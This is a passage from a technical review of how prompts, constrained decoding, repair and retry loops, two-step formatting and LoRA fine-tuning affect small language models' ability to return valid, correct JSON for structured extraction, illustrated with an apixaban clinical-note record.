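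In the apixaban prompt, "without dose or frequency" is meant to prevent a merged value such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily", and "copied exactly" to prevent "normal". A JSON Schema can carry the same information in its "description" entries. For example, Tenckhoff and colleagues' schema for support tickets describes the report date as day, month and year and adds a pattern the string must match.

Writing the definitions can also show that people disagree about a field. For their liver tumour reports, Spaanderman and colleagues had to revise the prompt and the reference answers together, because early results exposed gaps in the answers. The best model eventually scored 0.95 on that task. On melanoma reports, the best set-up scored only 0.30 on whether a report was a revision, a field where the human annotators' agreement score was 0.59.

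### A rule for missing values

Telling a small model to write null for a missing value is sensible, but the model may still invent one. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting, which nobody could tell from that information. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models described a reaction anyway. The schema allowed null or "insufficient_evidence" in the middle column and required a value for every field in the last column.

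| Model | Ordinary prose | JSON, may decline | JSON, value required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent reactions. That fits GPT-5.5, which gave honest answers until the schema did not allow them. It fits the small models less well, because most of them also invented reactions when answering in ordinary prose.

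A direct instruction not to infer sentiment helped only some models. With required fields, it made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B or either of the Gemma 4 models, while Phi-4 went from inventing an answer every time to always returning null. That test had only ten trials per model.

These rates are probably too high for the apixaban note. A model can guess at the replies to a post about a controversial policy, but it has little basis for guessing a blood pressure that the note omits. The rule is still worth including because without it, the model has no correct way to fill a required field when the value is missing. A simple check is to delete the blood pressure from some notes and count how often the model supplies one.

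Telling models that they may list fewer items can also make them miss more true ones. Barali and Paudel added a line to the prompts that set a minimum of k items: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." The share of lists that were too long fell from 55.4% to 31%, slightly below the share with no minimum. But the models missed 24.3% of the true items, compared with 17.0% with no minimum.

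### "JSON only" and starting the reply

An instruction to return only JSON works for some models but not others. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a study of doctors' notes, Mistral returned a clean JSON object every time. The DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added a code fence, GPT-OSS 20B did so occasionally, and some others added helpful remarks. Llama 3.2 left out commas in two responses, an error that no instruction about extra text would prevent.

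It may help to name the specific error in the prompt, as in "No code fence." The instruction "Return only JSON" doesn't clearly rule out a fence, since chat windows usually present JSON in a fenced block.

Starting the reply for the model works differently, because the model continues from the text the software has supplied. If the reply already begins with an opening brace, a greeting cannot come first, and the most likely continuation is a key in quotation marks. A longer start, such as `{"age":`, also sets the first key. A start of this kind might have helped Qwen3.5 9B, which wrote "result" where the prompt specified "answers", but nobody has tried this.

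In prefilling, the programmer places the first characters of the answer, such as an opening brace, directly after the chat template's marker for the beginning of the answer. The programmer has to add these characters back before parsing, because the model's output doesn't contain them. Prefilling is easy with a downloaded model, but a hosted service may not allow it. It also can't stop the model from adding a comment after the closing brace.

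The evidence that adding examples and prefilling the start of the reply improve compliance comes from an older model, Llama-2-13B-chat. In *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia*, Li, Panasyuk and Callison-Burch (2024) mainly used GPT-4 to find persuasive wording, but they also tried the Llama model on 217 articles. It first had to answer 12 true-or-false questions about a paragraph, in the form "Q1: True (conf:70)". A program could read fewer than 10% of its replies when the prompt had one example, and about 90% when the prompt had three and the reply already began with "Q1:". The paper reports the two changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

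The content of the answers did not improve to match their format. Llama-2 answered "True" to most questions, usually with a confidence of 90 or more, so it produced many more false positives than GPT-4. In a second step, the model had to copy the persuasive phrases, and the software started each reply with a quotation mark. Llama-2 tended to pick shorter phrases than GPT-4. Newer small models seldom need this much help with syntax, at least on short texts.

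### LLMStructBench: prompts with and without enforcement

LLMStructBench, a benchmark by Tenckhoff and colleagues, is the best test of how prompts and software settings combine. Its 995 emails are divided evenly among five scenarios. GPT-4o generated each record and then wrote an email around it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The benchmark tests 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and 16 of those models are small.

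The models ran on Ollama, a program for running open models locally. Its "format" setting can be turned off, set to JSON mode, or set to enforce a full schema through constrained decoding. The prompt either included the schema and a filled example or did not mention structure. The benchmark covers five of the six possible combinations.

| Prompt | Format setting | Correct outputs | Failed outputs | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing keys or values |
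|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | JSON mode | 2,271 | 726 | 45,951 | 28,797 |
| No schema | Schema enforced | 6,129 | 135 | 28,903 | 1,242 |
| Schema and example | Off | 7,791 | 1,597 | 14,171 | 2,879 |
| Schema and example | JSON mode | 6,800 | 445 | 15,792 | 13,506 |
| Schema and example | Schema enforced | 7,646 | 18 | 20,652 | 1,169 |

Each row covers 21,890 outputs. The last two columns count individual faults, so one output can contribute several.

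Adding enforcement to the full prompt cut failures from 7.3% of outputs to 0.1%. The share of correct outputs hardly changed, from 35.6% to 34.9%, while the number of wrong values and extra keys rose by 46%. Part of that rise occurred because failed outputs have no values to count, and enforcement made 1,579 more outputs readable. But enforcement also made some good outputs worse. DeepSeek-R1 14B had almost no failures with the prompt alone, and its correct outputs still fell from 433 to 364.

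The weakest models gained the most. With the prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B got at most 205 records right, and more than a third of its faulty records lacked a key. With enforcement, it got 390 right and omitted no keys, and nearly all its remaining errors were wrong values.

JSON mode was a poor compromise. Compared with the prompt alone, it reduced failures but made missing keys and values almost five times as common.

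To find the best combination for each model, Tenckhoff and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct output and deducted 15 for a failure, 2 for a missing key or value and 1 for a wrong value or extra key. The prompt alone scored highest for 11 models, the prompt with enforcement for eight and the prompt with JSON mode for three. They conclude that the prompt alone is usually best. But applying the same points to the totals in the table gives enforcement about 53,200 points, compared with 34,000 for the prompt alone. Most models do fine without enforcement, but a few fail often enough to pull down the total. Enforcement is therefore safer for anyone who has not yet tested their particular model.

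Most of those failures came from the Phi-3 family, especially the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 and Phi-3.5. Tenckhoff and colleagues don't explain them. The scoring program extracts JSON from any text around it, so code fences and preambles can't be the reason. The newer Phi-4-mini is just as small and did well, so size can't be the reason either. With enforcement, Phi-3 produced 298 correct records.

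The benchmark ranks models by a composite score, the average of a field score $F$ and a document score $D$:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}F + \tfrac{1}{2}D \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{tests}}\left(1 - \frac{\text{failed}}{\text{tests}}\right)$$

The field score is an F1 in which values count for three quarters and keys for one quarter. The document score punishes failures twice, because a failed output also isn't a correct one. A model that gets half the records right and fails on the other half scores 0.25, not 0.5. These are some of the results for the prompt without enforcement:

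| Model | Field score | Document score | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
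| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The field score barely differs between models. It almost certainly excludes failed outputs, because otherwise Phi-3 would not match a 70B model. The published formula also gives a string full credit if no more than a tenth of its characters differ, so "2024-03-13" would count as a perfect match for "2024-03-12". That error does lower the document score, which determines most of the ranking.

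Size has a weak effect. Gemma 3 12B beat every 70B model except Llama 3.1, and Qwen3 1.7B tied with a model from the same family almost 19 times its size. Very small models can still do badly, as Gemma 3 1B did. Even the best models made at least one error in nearly half of the records. Every message contains all the required information, so the benchmark can't test a rule for handling missing values. It also predates Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

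### Letting a stronger model write the prompt

Software can also do the rewording. Galeone and colleagues built a prompt optimiser called AloLab, which works in rounds:

1. The small model answers a set of practice problems.
2. A program checks whether each output is valid JSON and whether the answer is right.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, looks for recurring faults in the outputs and rewrites the system prompt.

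After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the prompt that scored best on a separate set of problems. The tests used mathematics, not extraction. The table gives joint accuracy, in per cent, on 1,319 school-level word problems. AloLab's figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | No system prompt | Fixed prompt | Constrained decoding | Fixed prompt, constrained | AloLab prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
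| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 44.4 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 74.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | not run | not run | 95.2 |

The zeros in the first column mean little, because without a system prompt nobody had asked the models for JSON. The fixed prompt asked for a JSON object with two named keys but didn't mention code fences, and Gemma 2 and GPT-4o put one around every answer. Adding a rule that included "no markdown, no code blocks, no extra text" raised Gemma's joint accuracy on the validation problems from zero to about 80% in one step.

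Anyone who reads a single output can see the fence and write the same rule, even if, as Galeone and colleagues argue, nobody could have predicted this fault without watching the model. A fairer baseline would have been the fixed prompt with that rule added, which they didn't test. Reading the answers from inside the fences would have worked just as well, judging by Gemma's score with the fallback parser.

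The results for constrained decoding are also hard to interpret. The grammar enforced JSON, but the prompts gave no instructions about the format. 52.4% of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as running the model without a system prompt, whereas AloLab's prompts took about the same time or less.

AloLab increased the share of valid outputs from Llama 3.1 8B on advanced mathematics by changing how the model wrote formulas. The fixed prompt suggested LaTeX, which uses many backslashes. In JSON a backslash starts an escape sequence, so an unescaped `\sqrt` makes the object invalid. Claude told the model to write "sqrt(5)" and "3/4" rather than LaTeX with escaped backslashes. Valid outputs rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and joint accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%. The same approach could work in extraction, where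 changing how a value is written may be easier than teaching a small model to escape it.

The method depends heavily on the stronger model. When Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did the rewriting for Llama on the word problems, average joint accuracy was 61.0% and three of the five runs ended below 50%. Galeone and colleagues all work for Alomana, the company behind AloLab. They haven't yet tested it on other kinds of task.

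AloLab also needs practice documents with known answers, and a hospital would have to write invented notes for this. AloLab sends the small model's outputs to Claude, which runs on another company's servers, so using real notes would defeat the purpose of using a local model.

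## Repair, retries and formatting in a second step

Even a well-tested prompt leaves some outputs that a database will reject. The program that calls the model can deal with many of them without touching the weights, usually in this order:

1. Parse the output with a strict parser. If that works, go to step 4.
2. Remove any code fence and any text around the object, and parse again.
3. Repair small syntax errors, such as a trailing comma, and parse again.
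4. Validate the object against the schema and any extra checks.
5. If something is still wrong, ask the model again and include the error message.
6. After a fixed number of attempts, pass the note to a person.

The first four steps take almost no time, while each retry costs another run of the model.

### What a repair can break

Removing a code fence is safe because it doesn't change the object inside. The object still needs validating, since more than half of the fenced outputs in Verma's tests had another fault inside the fence.

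Repairing syntax involves guessing what the model meant. *GutenOCR* (2026), which describes models for reading scanned documents, uses a Python library called json_repair. The library tries to recover an object despite unbalanced brackets, missing commas, comments or surrounding text. Suppose the model reaches its length limit just before the end of the apixaban record:

```
{"age": 64, "drug": "apixaban", "dose_mg": 5,
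 "start_date": "2024-03-12", "blood_pressure": "128/6
```

A tolerant repair program adds the missing quotation mark and brace:

```json
{"age": 64, "drug": "apixaban", "dose_mg": 5,
 "start_date": "2024-03-12", "blood_pressure": "128/6"}
```

This record has all five fields with the right types, so it satisfies the schema, but the patient's blood pressure is now 128/6. A strict parser would have rejected the original. A pattern that requires at least two digits after the slash would catch this error, but no pattern can show that a list of medications has lost its last three entries. It is safer never to repair a truncated output. Serving programs normally report whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit.

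Renaming keys is also risky. After the repair, the *GutenOCR* pipeline treats any key whose name contains "text" or "label" as the text field, which works for a record with two fields. A similar rule for the apixaban record would correctly change "patient_age" to "age", but "dosage" also contains "age", so the rule could store the 5 mg dose as the patient's age. A fixed list of accepted synonyms avoids this and would have been enough for most of the records that Tan and colleagues rescued from Qwen3.5 9B, which had a single wrong key.

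Extra checks at the validation step can catch some wrong values. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes a pipeline for extracting data about lasers built from many thin layers. The model sometimes misplaced the decimal point, writing a layer width of 0.38 instead of 3.8, probably because it confused two units of length. The pipeline compares each number with an allowed range and checks that related lists have equal lengths. It then sends only the faulty field back to the model, with the expected units or range, so the correct values stay unchanged. In the apixaban record, a range check would catch a wrong age of 640 but not a wrong age of 46.

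A program can also ask a model to do the repair, and the wording of the prompt matters. The repair prompt in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), written for exam questions, forbids any change to words, numbers or spacing beyond what valid JSON requires. The one in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) lets the model skip an item that "seems like gibberish". Skipping is reasonable for a chat companion, but in a hospital the item could be an abbreviated laboratory result. Whatever the prompt, the program should check that every value in the repaired object also appears in the broken one.

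### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the program allows three attempts. Then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = q^3 \qquad\qquad \text{average number of calls} = 1 + q + q^2$$

If each attempt fails independently 20% of the time, 0.8% of notes still fail after three attempts, and the average is 1.24 calls per note. But independence is a strong assumption. Each row below starts from a 20% failure rate on the first attempt.

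| Situation | Still failing after three attempts | Calls per note |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| A tenth of notes always fail, the rest fail 11% of the time | 10.1% | 1.31 |
| Greedy decoding with an unchanged prompt | 20% | 1.40 |

In the last row, the model normally writes the same faulty output three times, so the retries cost money without fixing the error. To get a different output, the program has to change the prompt, switch to another model or use sampling. The companion system runs its Qwen model at temperature 0 for everything except JSON repair, where it uses 0.2 so that repeated attempts can differ.

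A temperature of 0.2 adds very little randomness. It raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. If the model gives a code fence a probability of 60% and an opening brace 40%, the brace comes up only about 12% of the time. A retry at that temperature mostly helps when the model was nearly undecided.

Retries also increase the number of valid but wrong records, because retrying stops at the first output that passes the checks. In the hospital example from the section on measurement, 80 of 100 outputs were valid, about 47 of them fully correct and 33 wrong. If three independent attempts raise the valid total to 99, and the new records are as accurate as the old ones, about 58 are correct and 41 wrong. The notes that needed a retry are probably harder than average, so fewer of the new records may be correct.

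A truncated output needs a retry with a higher length limit, and the second output may be valid but incomplete. In an example from *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), a model had to describe a diagram as JSON. Its first output broke off at the 1,024-token limit. With a limit of 2,048, it finished in 1,176 tokens, and the object satisfied the schema. However, one box in the diagram had arrows to five others, and the object listed only two of them and added an incorrect one. The two calls used 19,102 tokens in total, including the prompts, so counting only the successful call would understate token use.

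### What the error message should contain

Verma's experiment shows how a retry loop can waste attempts. The program added the validation error to the conversation after each failure and allowed three further attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first answers. After one error message, 240 of the second answers were valid, and by the end 451 tasks had succeeded.

The other 24 tasks failed because a text field was too long. The same field had been too long in the first answer, but because of the fence, the first error message was only about broken JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out. Verma recommends removing the fence and validating the object before writing the message, but hasn't tested whether this reduces failures. Every retry in the experiment included an error message, so the results can't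 separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again.

For the apixaban record, a useful message might read:

```
dose_mg: found "5 mg twice daily", expected a number in milligrams.
Correct this field and return the whole JSON object.
```

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) supports this kind of message, although its two quantised models played text adventure games. With raw error text, success in a subset of 15 games did not improve between four and eight calls. With messages that stated where the failure occurred, what was observed and what was expected, the Llama model kept improving up to six calls. The same details worked nearly as well in prose as in JSON.

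Sometimes outputs fail because the schema's limits are too strict. In Verma's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded length limits 18 times, often by a small margin, such as 251 to 315 characters against a limit of 250. All 18 outputs passed when Verma checked them against a schema with higher limits. If nothing downstream depends on the limit, raising it is more efficient than retrying.

All of Verma's models were hosted, and a small open-weight model may make less use of an error message. Retries also need a limit because the calls add up. Haiku needed 9.4 calls for each completed run of a three-step task that could have taken three calls.

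When the attempts run out, the program should give a person the note, the last output and the error. At 1,000 notes a day, that person would have eight notes to check by hand if 0.8% still fail, and 101 if 10.1% do. They see only the outputs that failed the checks, so someone also needs to compare a random sample of the accepted records with the original notes.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

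Two-step extraction separates finding the information from writing JSON. For the apixaban note, the model first gives the five facts in ordinary language. It might answer that the patient is 64, began apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 12 March 2024 and had a blood pressure of 128/68. The model then receives a second prompt containing this answer and the schema, and writes the JSON object. Ray calls the general pattern delayed packaging. A variant called draft-conditioned constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model works from its own draft.

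Answering freely and then reformatting helps with reasoning. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. The method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues warn that simple extraction may benefit less because it requires less reasoning.

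*A Simple but Effective Approach to Improve Structured Language Model Output* (Li, Ramprasad and Zhang, 2024) reports an early test on extraction. Its method, Generate and Organize, first prompts the model to find one type of item, such as diseases, and to think step by step. It then prompts the model to remove irrelevant items, and finally to produce a one-column table in the exact words of the source. The comparison method also had a clean-up step, but requested the table from the start. The scores are exact-match F1 in per cent for names in news articles and for chemicals and diseases in biomedical abstracts.

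| Model | News, table from the start | News, table at the end | Biomedical, table from the start | Biomedical, table at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 39.3 | 37.9 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.8 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.3 | 51.3 | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |

Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral gained on both datasets, while the LLaMA-2 models had mixed results. LLaMA-2 7B also lost about 5 and 8 points on two further datasets. Li and colleagues say this is because the LLaMA-2 models, unlike Mistral and Mixtral, rarely explained their answers even when they were free to. So the first step produced little more than a bare list, and the later steps gave errors more chances to spread.

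These scores measure the extracted values and only weakly reflect format compliance. On two relation-extraction datasets, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B produced no valid responses in preliminary tests, so Li and colleagues left them out. The method also tended to return longer phrases with extra modifiers, which is a drawback for a field that should contain only a drug's name.

### CienaLLM: a second call on twelve models

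Vela-Tambo, Gracia and Dominguez-Castro (2025) measure the effect on format much better in *CienaLLM*. They used 12 open-weight models to identify the effects of drought in Spanish news articles. The schema had true-or-false fields for agriculture, livestock, water resources and energy. They tested each model with every combination of four optional prompting techniques, with and without a second formatting call, for a total of 384 set-ups. All the models used greedy decoding.

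The software can also enforce the format through tool calling, in which the model fills in the arguments of a predefined function. The Gemma models didn't support this on the chosen server, so every run relied on a written request for JSON. The study therefore can't show whether a second call is better than enforcement.

The table gives averages for the small models at 4-bit precision, and for all 12 models together.

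| Model | Invalid, one call | Invalid, two calls | F1, one call | F1, two calls | Seconds, one call | Seconds, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5% | 0% | 77.6 | 76.6 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.7% | 0% | 77.3 | 74.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0 | 72.7 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | under 0.1% | 0% | 81.9 | 81.5 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6% | 4.4% | 79.3 | 81.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
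| Gemma 3 12B | 0.3% | 0% | 79.6 | 81.1 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| All 12 models | 4.0% | 0.7% | 80.3 | 80.8 | 10.2 | 16.1 |

The second call helped the two Llama models a great deal. Qwen2.5 7B already made almost no format errors, so the second call only slowed it down. Vela-Tambo and colleagues therefore recommend a second call only for models that often break the format, and expect it to be needed less as models improve.

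They conclude that the second call didn't affect accuracy. This is true on average, but F1 fell by 2 to 3 points for Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. F1 covers only valid outputs, and these two models had few invalid ones, so a change in which articles counted can't explain much of the drop. Information lost between the calls is a plausible cause, because the formatting prompt contained the model's first answer but not the article. The second call couldn't recover anything the first answer had left out or expressed vaguely. In Generate and Organize, the source text stays in the conversation for the last step.

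The benefit also depended heavily on the task. With the second call switched on, Qwen2.5 3B had no invalid outputs on the test articles about drought effects. But 25% of its outputs were invalid when it only had to decide whether an article was about drought, and 62% were invalid when it had to list the affected provinces. Half of Qwen2.5 7B's province lists were also invalid. Vela-Tambo and colleagues don't explain these failures. The formatting prompt for provinces requested JSON but also included an instruction to infer provinces from any other places in the answer.

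One optional technique used a second call to have the model check the values in its answer and correct any mistakes. This added 7.8 seconds per article and did not change the average scores of the Llama and Qwen models.

### Giving the formatting to another model

The model that finds information best may format it less well than another model. Koletsis, Varlamis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity Extraction from High-Level Corruption Schemes via Large Language Models*, extracted the names of people and organisations from news about financial crime. One model read each article and returned a list of names. If the list failed a format check, the program sent it to Qwen2 7B with a short instruction to restructure it.

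Qwen2 7B made no JSON errors in 525 runs, and Gemma 2 9B made four. But Qwen2 7B found only 57% of the people named in the articles, while Gemma 2 9B found 95%. Using Qwen2 7B only for formatting therefore made sense.

The difference in format errors is weak evidence, because the 525 runs covered only 15 articles, each with seven prompts and five repeats. If the two models were equally reliable, Gemma would still make all four errors about one time in 16. The required format was also just a list of names in quotation marks, which is easier to produce than five fields of different types. Koletsis and colleagues don't report how many replies needed restructuring.

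The delay depends on how often the first model fails. Gemma 7B, an older model, needed the helper almost every time and took 67.6 seconds to process the 15 articles, compared with 14.0 seconds for Gemma 2 9B. A second model also takes up memory. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a 7B and a 9B model together need about 8 GB.

Calling the formatter only after a failure adds much less delay than calling it every time. In the CienaLLM study, the second call added an average of 5.9 seconds per article. Making that call only for the 4% of outputs that were invalid would have cut the average delay to about a quarter of a second. The first call would then have to attempt the JSON itself, giving up any benefit of answering in free text. That could be a real loss for reasoning tasks, but the extraction scores in CienaLLM suggest that extraction would lose little.

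## What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the task, whereas prompts, repairs and retries leave the model unchanged. For the apixaban schema, each example would be a clinical note paired with its correct record. Producing those records is more work than writing a prompt, but the gains for small models can be very large.

### Training on notes and records

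For a prompt $x$ and a correct record $y$ of $n$ tokens, supervised fine-tuning computes a loss from the model's own probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to other examples. Suppose an untuned model starts its answer with a code fence 60% of the time and an opening brace 40%. The brace then adds −ln 0.4, or 0.92, to the loss. Once training has raised its probability to 99%, it adds only 0.01. The loss normally covers only the record, not the clinical note, because the model doesn't need to write notes.

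A fixed format is easy to learn through fine-tuning. In 100 training records for the apixaban schema, the braces, key names and most of the punctuation are identical, so the model can get them right without using the note. The drug, dose and date vary between records, so the model has to learn where notes mention them and how the annotators wanted them written, which takes more varied examples. The loss weights a comma and a digit of the dose equally, but once the model has learned the format, the commas add almost nothing to the loss, and further training mostly affects how the model predicts the values.

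Training all the weights of an 8B model takes far more memory than running it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If $W$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

$B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix. The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 32, and $\alpha$ is a fixed setting that scales the change. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

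Llama 3.1 8B contains matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights each. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for each of these matrices, or 0.4% of the original count. For all the main matrices in the model, it trains about 21 million. These are stored in a small file called an adapter, and a hospital could keep one for each of its schemas.

### The first scientific-text extractors

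In *Structured information extraction from complex scientific text with fine-tuned large language models* (2022), Dunn, Dagdelen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 500 pairs of materials science passages and records. They described the output, a record with fixed fields, as a precisely formatted "summary". In the journal version, *Structured information extraction from scientific text with large language models* (2024), Dagdelen, Dunn and colleagues added Llama-2 70B, which they fine-tuned using LoRA at rank 8. Because these models are large, the results are weak evidence about small ones.

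Dagdelen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3 to link materials to their dopants, which are impurities added to change a material's properties. After training on 413 sentences, Llama-2 reached an F1 score of 0.82 and GPT-3 reached 0.73 on a test set of only 77 sentences. In two harder tasks based on whole abstracts, GPT-3 scored higher on all nine relations tested. The researchers reported that Llama-2's scores on these tasks were 20 to 30% lower on average, but the average gap in their table is about 15%.

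About 99% of the outputs parsed. Most of the failures were records truncated because the token limit was set to 512 or 1,024, which was too low for some abstracts.

Dagdelen and colleagues also measured how many training examples GPT-3 needed to learn a format, using a simple pattern of English sentences instead of JSON. With fewer than about 10 examples, it scored zero because its sentences had the wrong structure. At about 20 examples, the number of correctly structured outputs rose sharply. The values kept improving, but each further gain took more examples.

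For the tasks with whole abstracts, the training records contained normalised values, such as "LiCoO2" where the text had "Li Co O2". The models learned these conventions from the examples, without written rules. This made exact matching too strict a test. When an expert read GPT-3's outputs for a tenth of the abstracts and accepted equivalent wordings, the score for material names was 0.82, compared with 0.46 under exact matching. But the models also sometimes wrote "SiO2" when the text mentioned only silica, adding a chemically correct formula that was not in the text.

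A partly trained model can help produce its own training data. Annotators spent 57% less time per abstract correcting drafts from a model trained on 300 abstracts than correcting drafts from a model trained on a single abstract.

### How many examples a small model needs

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for hospitals in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*. They built a software library called Strata and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on four kinds of report. The table gives the percentage of reports with every field correct. The last column gives the number of training reports with which the model matched a second human annotator.

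| Reports | Training reports | Untuned | Tuned | Second annotator | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 391 | 42.9 | 91.5 | 75.5 | 100 |
| Kidney pathology | 95 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 95 |
| Prostate MRI | 172 | 28.5 | 91.5 | 83.1 | 43 |
| Bone marrow pathology | 289 | 76.6 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 72 |
| Average | | 55.8 | 90.0 | 81.9 | |

The average of 90.0% comes from the full training sets, although the abstract pairs human-level accuracy with "≤ 100 training reports". For three of the four datasets, the number in the last column is about a quarter of the training set, the smallest share Liu and colleagues tried, so even fewer reports might have been enough to match the annotator. Training took one to three hours on a single graphics card, which would have cost at most $2.40 to rent.

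GPT-4 averaged 86.1% without training on the task. Two medical models scored 39.1% and 16.7%, both below the untuned Llama, so general medical training does not replace training on the task.

"Human level" here refers only to agreement with the first annotator, whose habits a tuned model can learn in a way that the second annotator can't. Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between the two annotators and attributed 39.4% to ambiguity in the reports and 48.7% to human error. The kidney test set is also small, with 72 reports.

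The fields are mostly categories, such as whether a cancer is present and on which side, so the results don't show how well tuning teaches a model to copy a drug name or build a date. They also don't separate format from content, because either an unreadable answer or a wrong diagnosis makes the whole report count as wrong. Liu and colleagues did adjust the prompts and parsing scripts to suit the untuned models, which should have prevented many format failures.

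The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, mattered much more than the LoRA rank. In a version trained on all four datasets together, accuracy was 80.3% at a rate of 10⁻⁵, 89.3% at 10⁻⁴ and 5.0% at 10⁻³.

In *Low-Resource Fine-Tuning for Multi-Task Structured Information Extraction*, Chih and Hou (2025) fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on three tasks at once, including extracting information as JSON. The table shows how many of 300 test outputs a standard parser could read.

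| Training examples per task | Parseable outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 48% |
| 300 | 267 | 89% |
| 500 | 282 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 288 | 96% |

GPT-3 needed far fewer examples, about 20, but on a different task. Each of Chih and Hou's JSON examples had its own instruction and its own set of fields, so the model had to learn JSON in general rather than one fixed record. They also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than the best one in Strata. Every run went through its data 100 times, so a run with ten times as many examples also had ten times as many updates. A higher learning rate might have produced readable output from 100 examples.

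GPT-4o-mini wrote both the texts and the reference answers. Chih and Hou scored the content by word overlap and similarity of meaning, which can't show whether individual fields were right.

### How much of the gain is format

The Mastercard study gives the clearest separation of format from content. Huang and colleagues tested eight models with two prompts each, before and after LoRA training on 6,125 transaction lines. One prompt included the ten required keys as an empty JSON template and told the model to analyse the line silently first. The other only named the keys within its extraction rules. Here is a selection of the results, in per cent:

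| Model | Template in prompt | Schema validity, untuned | F1, untuned | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Yes | 100.0 | 2.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | No | 0.0 | 27.1 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 100.0 | 59.1 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | No | 4.0 | 75.8 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 97.5 | 58.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 18.1 | 69.8 | 96.6 |

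Training raised F1 by 20.8 to 92.1 points across the 16 combinations. After training, at least 95.6% of outputs satisfied the schema in every combination.

Qwen3.5 0.8B with the template gained the most from fine-tuning, and the gain was entirely in content. Its untuned outputs all satisfied the schema but had almost no correct values, as would happen if the model simply returned the empty template. Without the template, the untuned model never produced a valid object but found ten times as much of the information.

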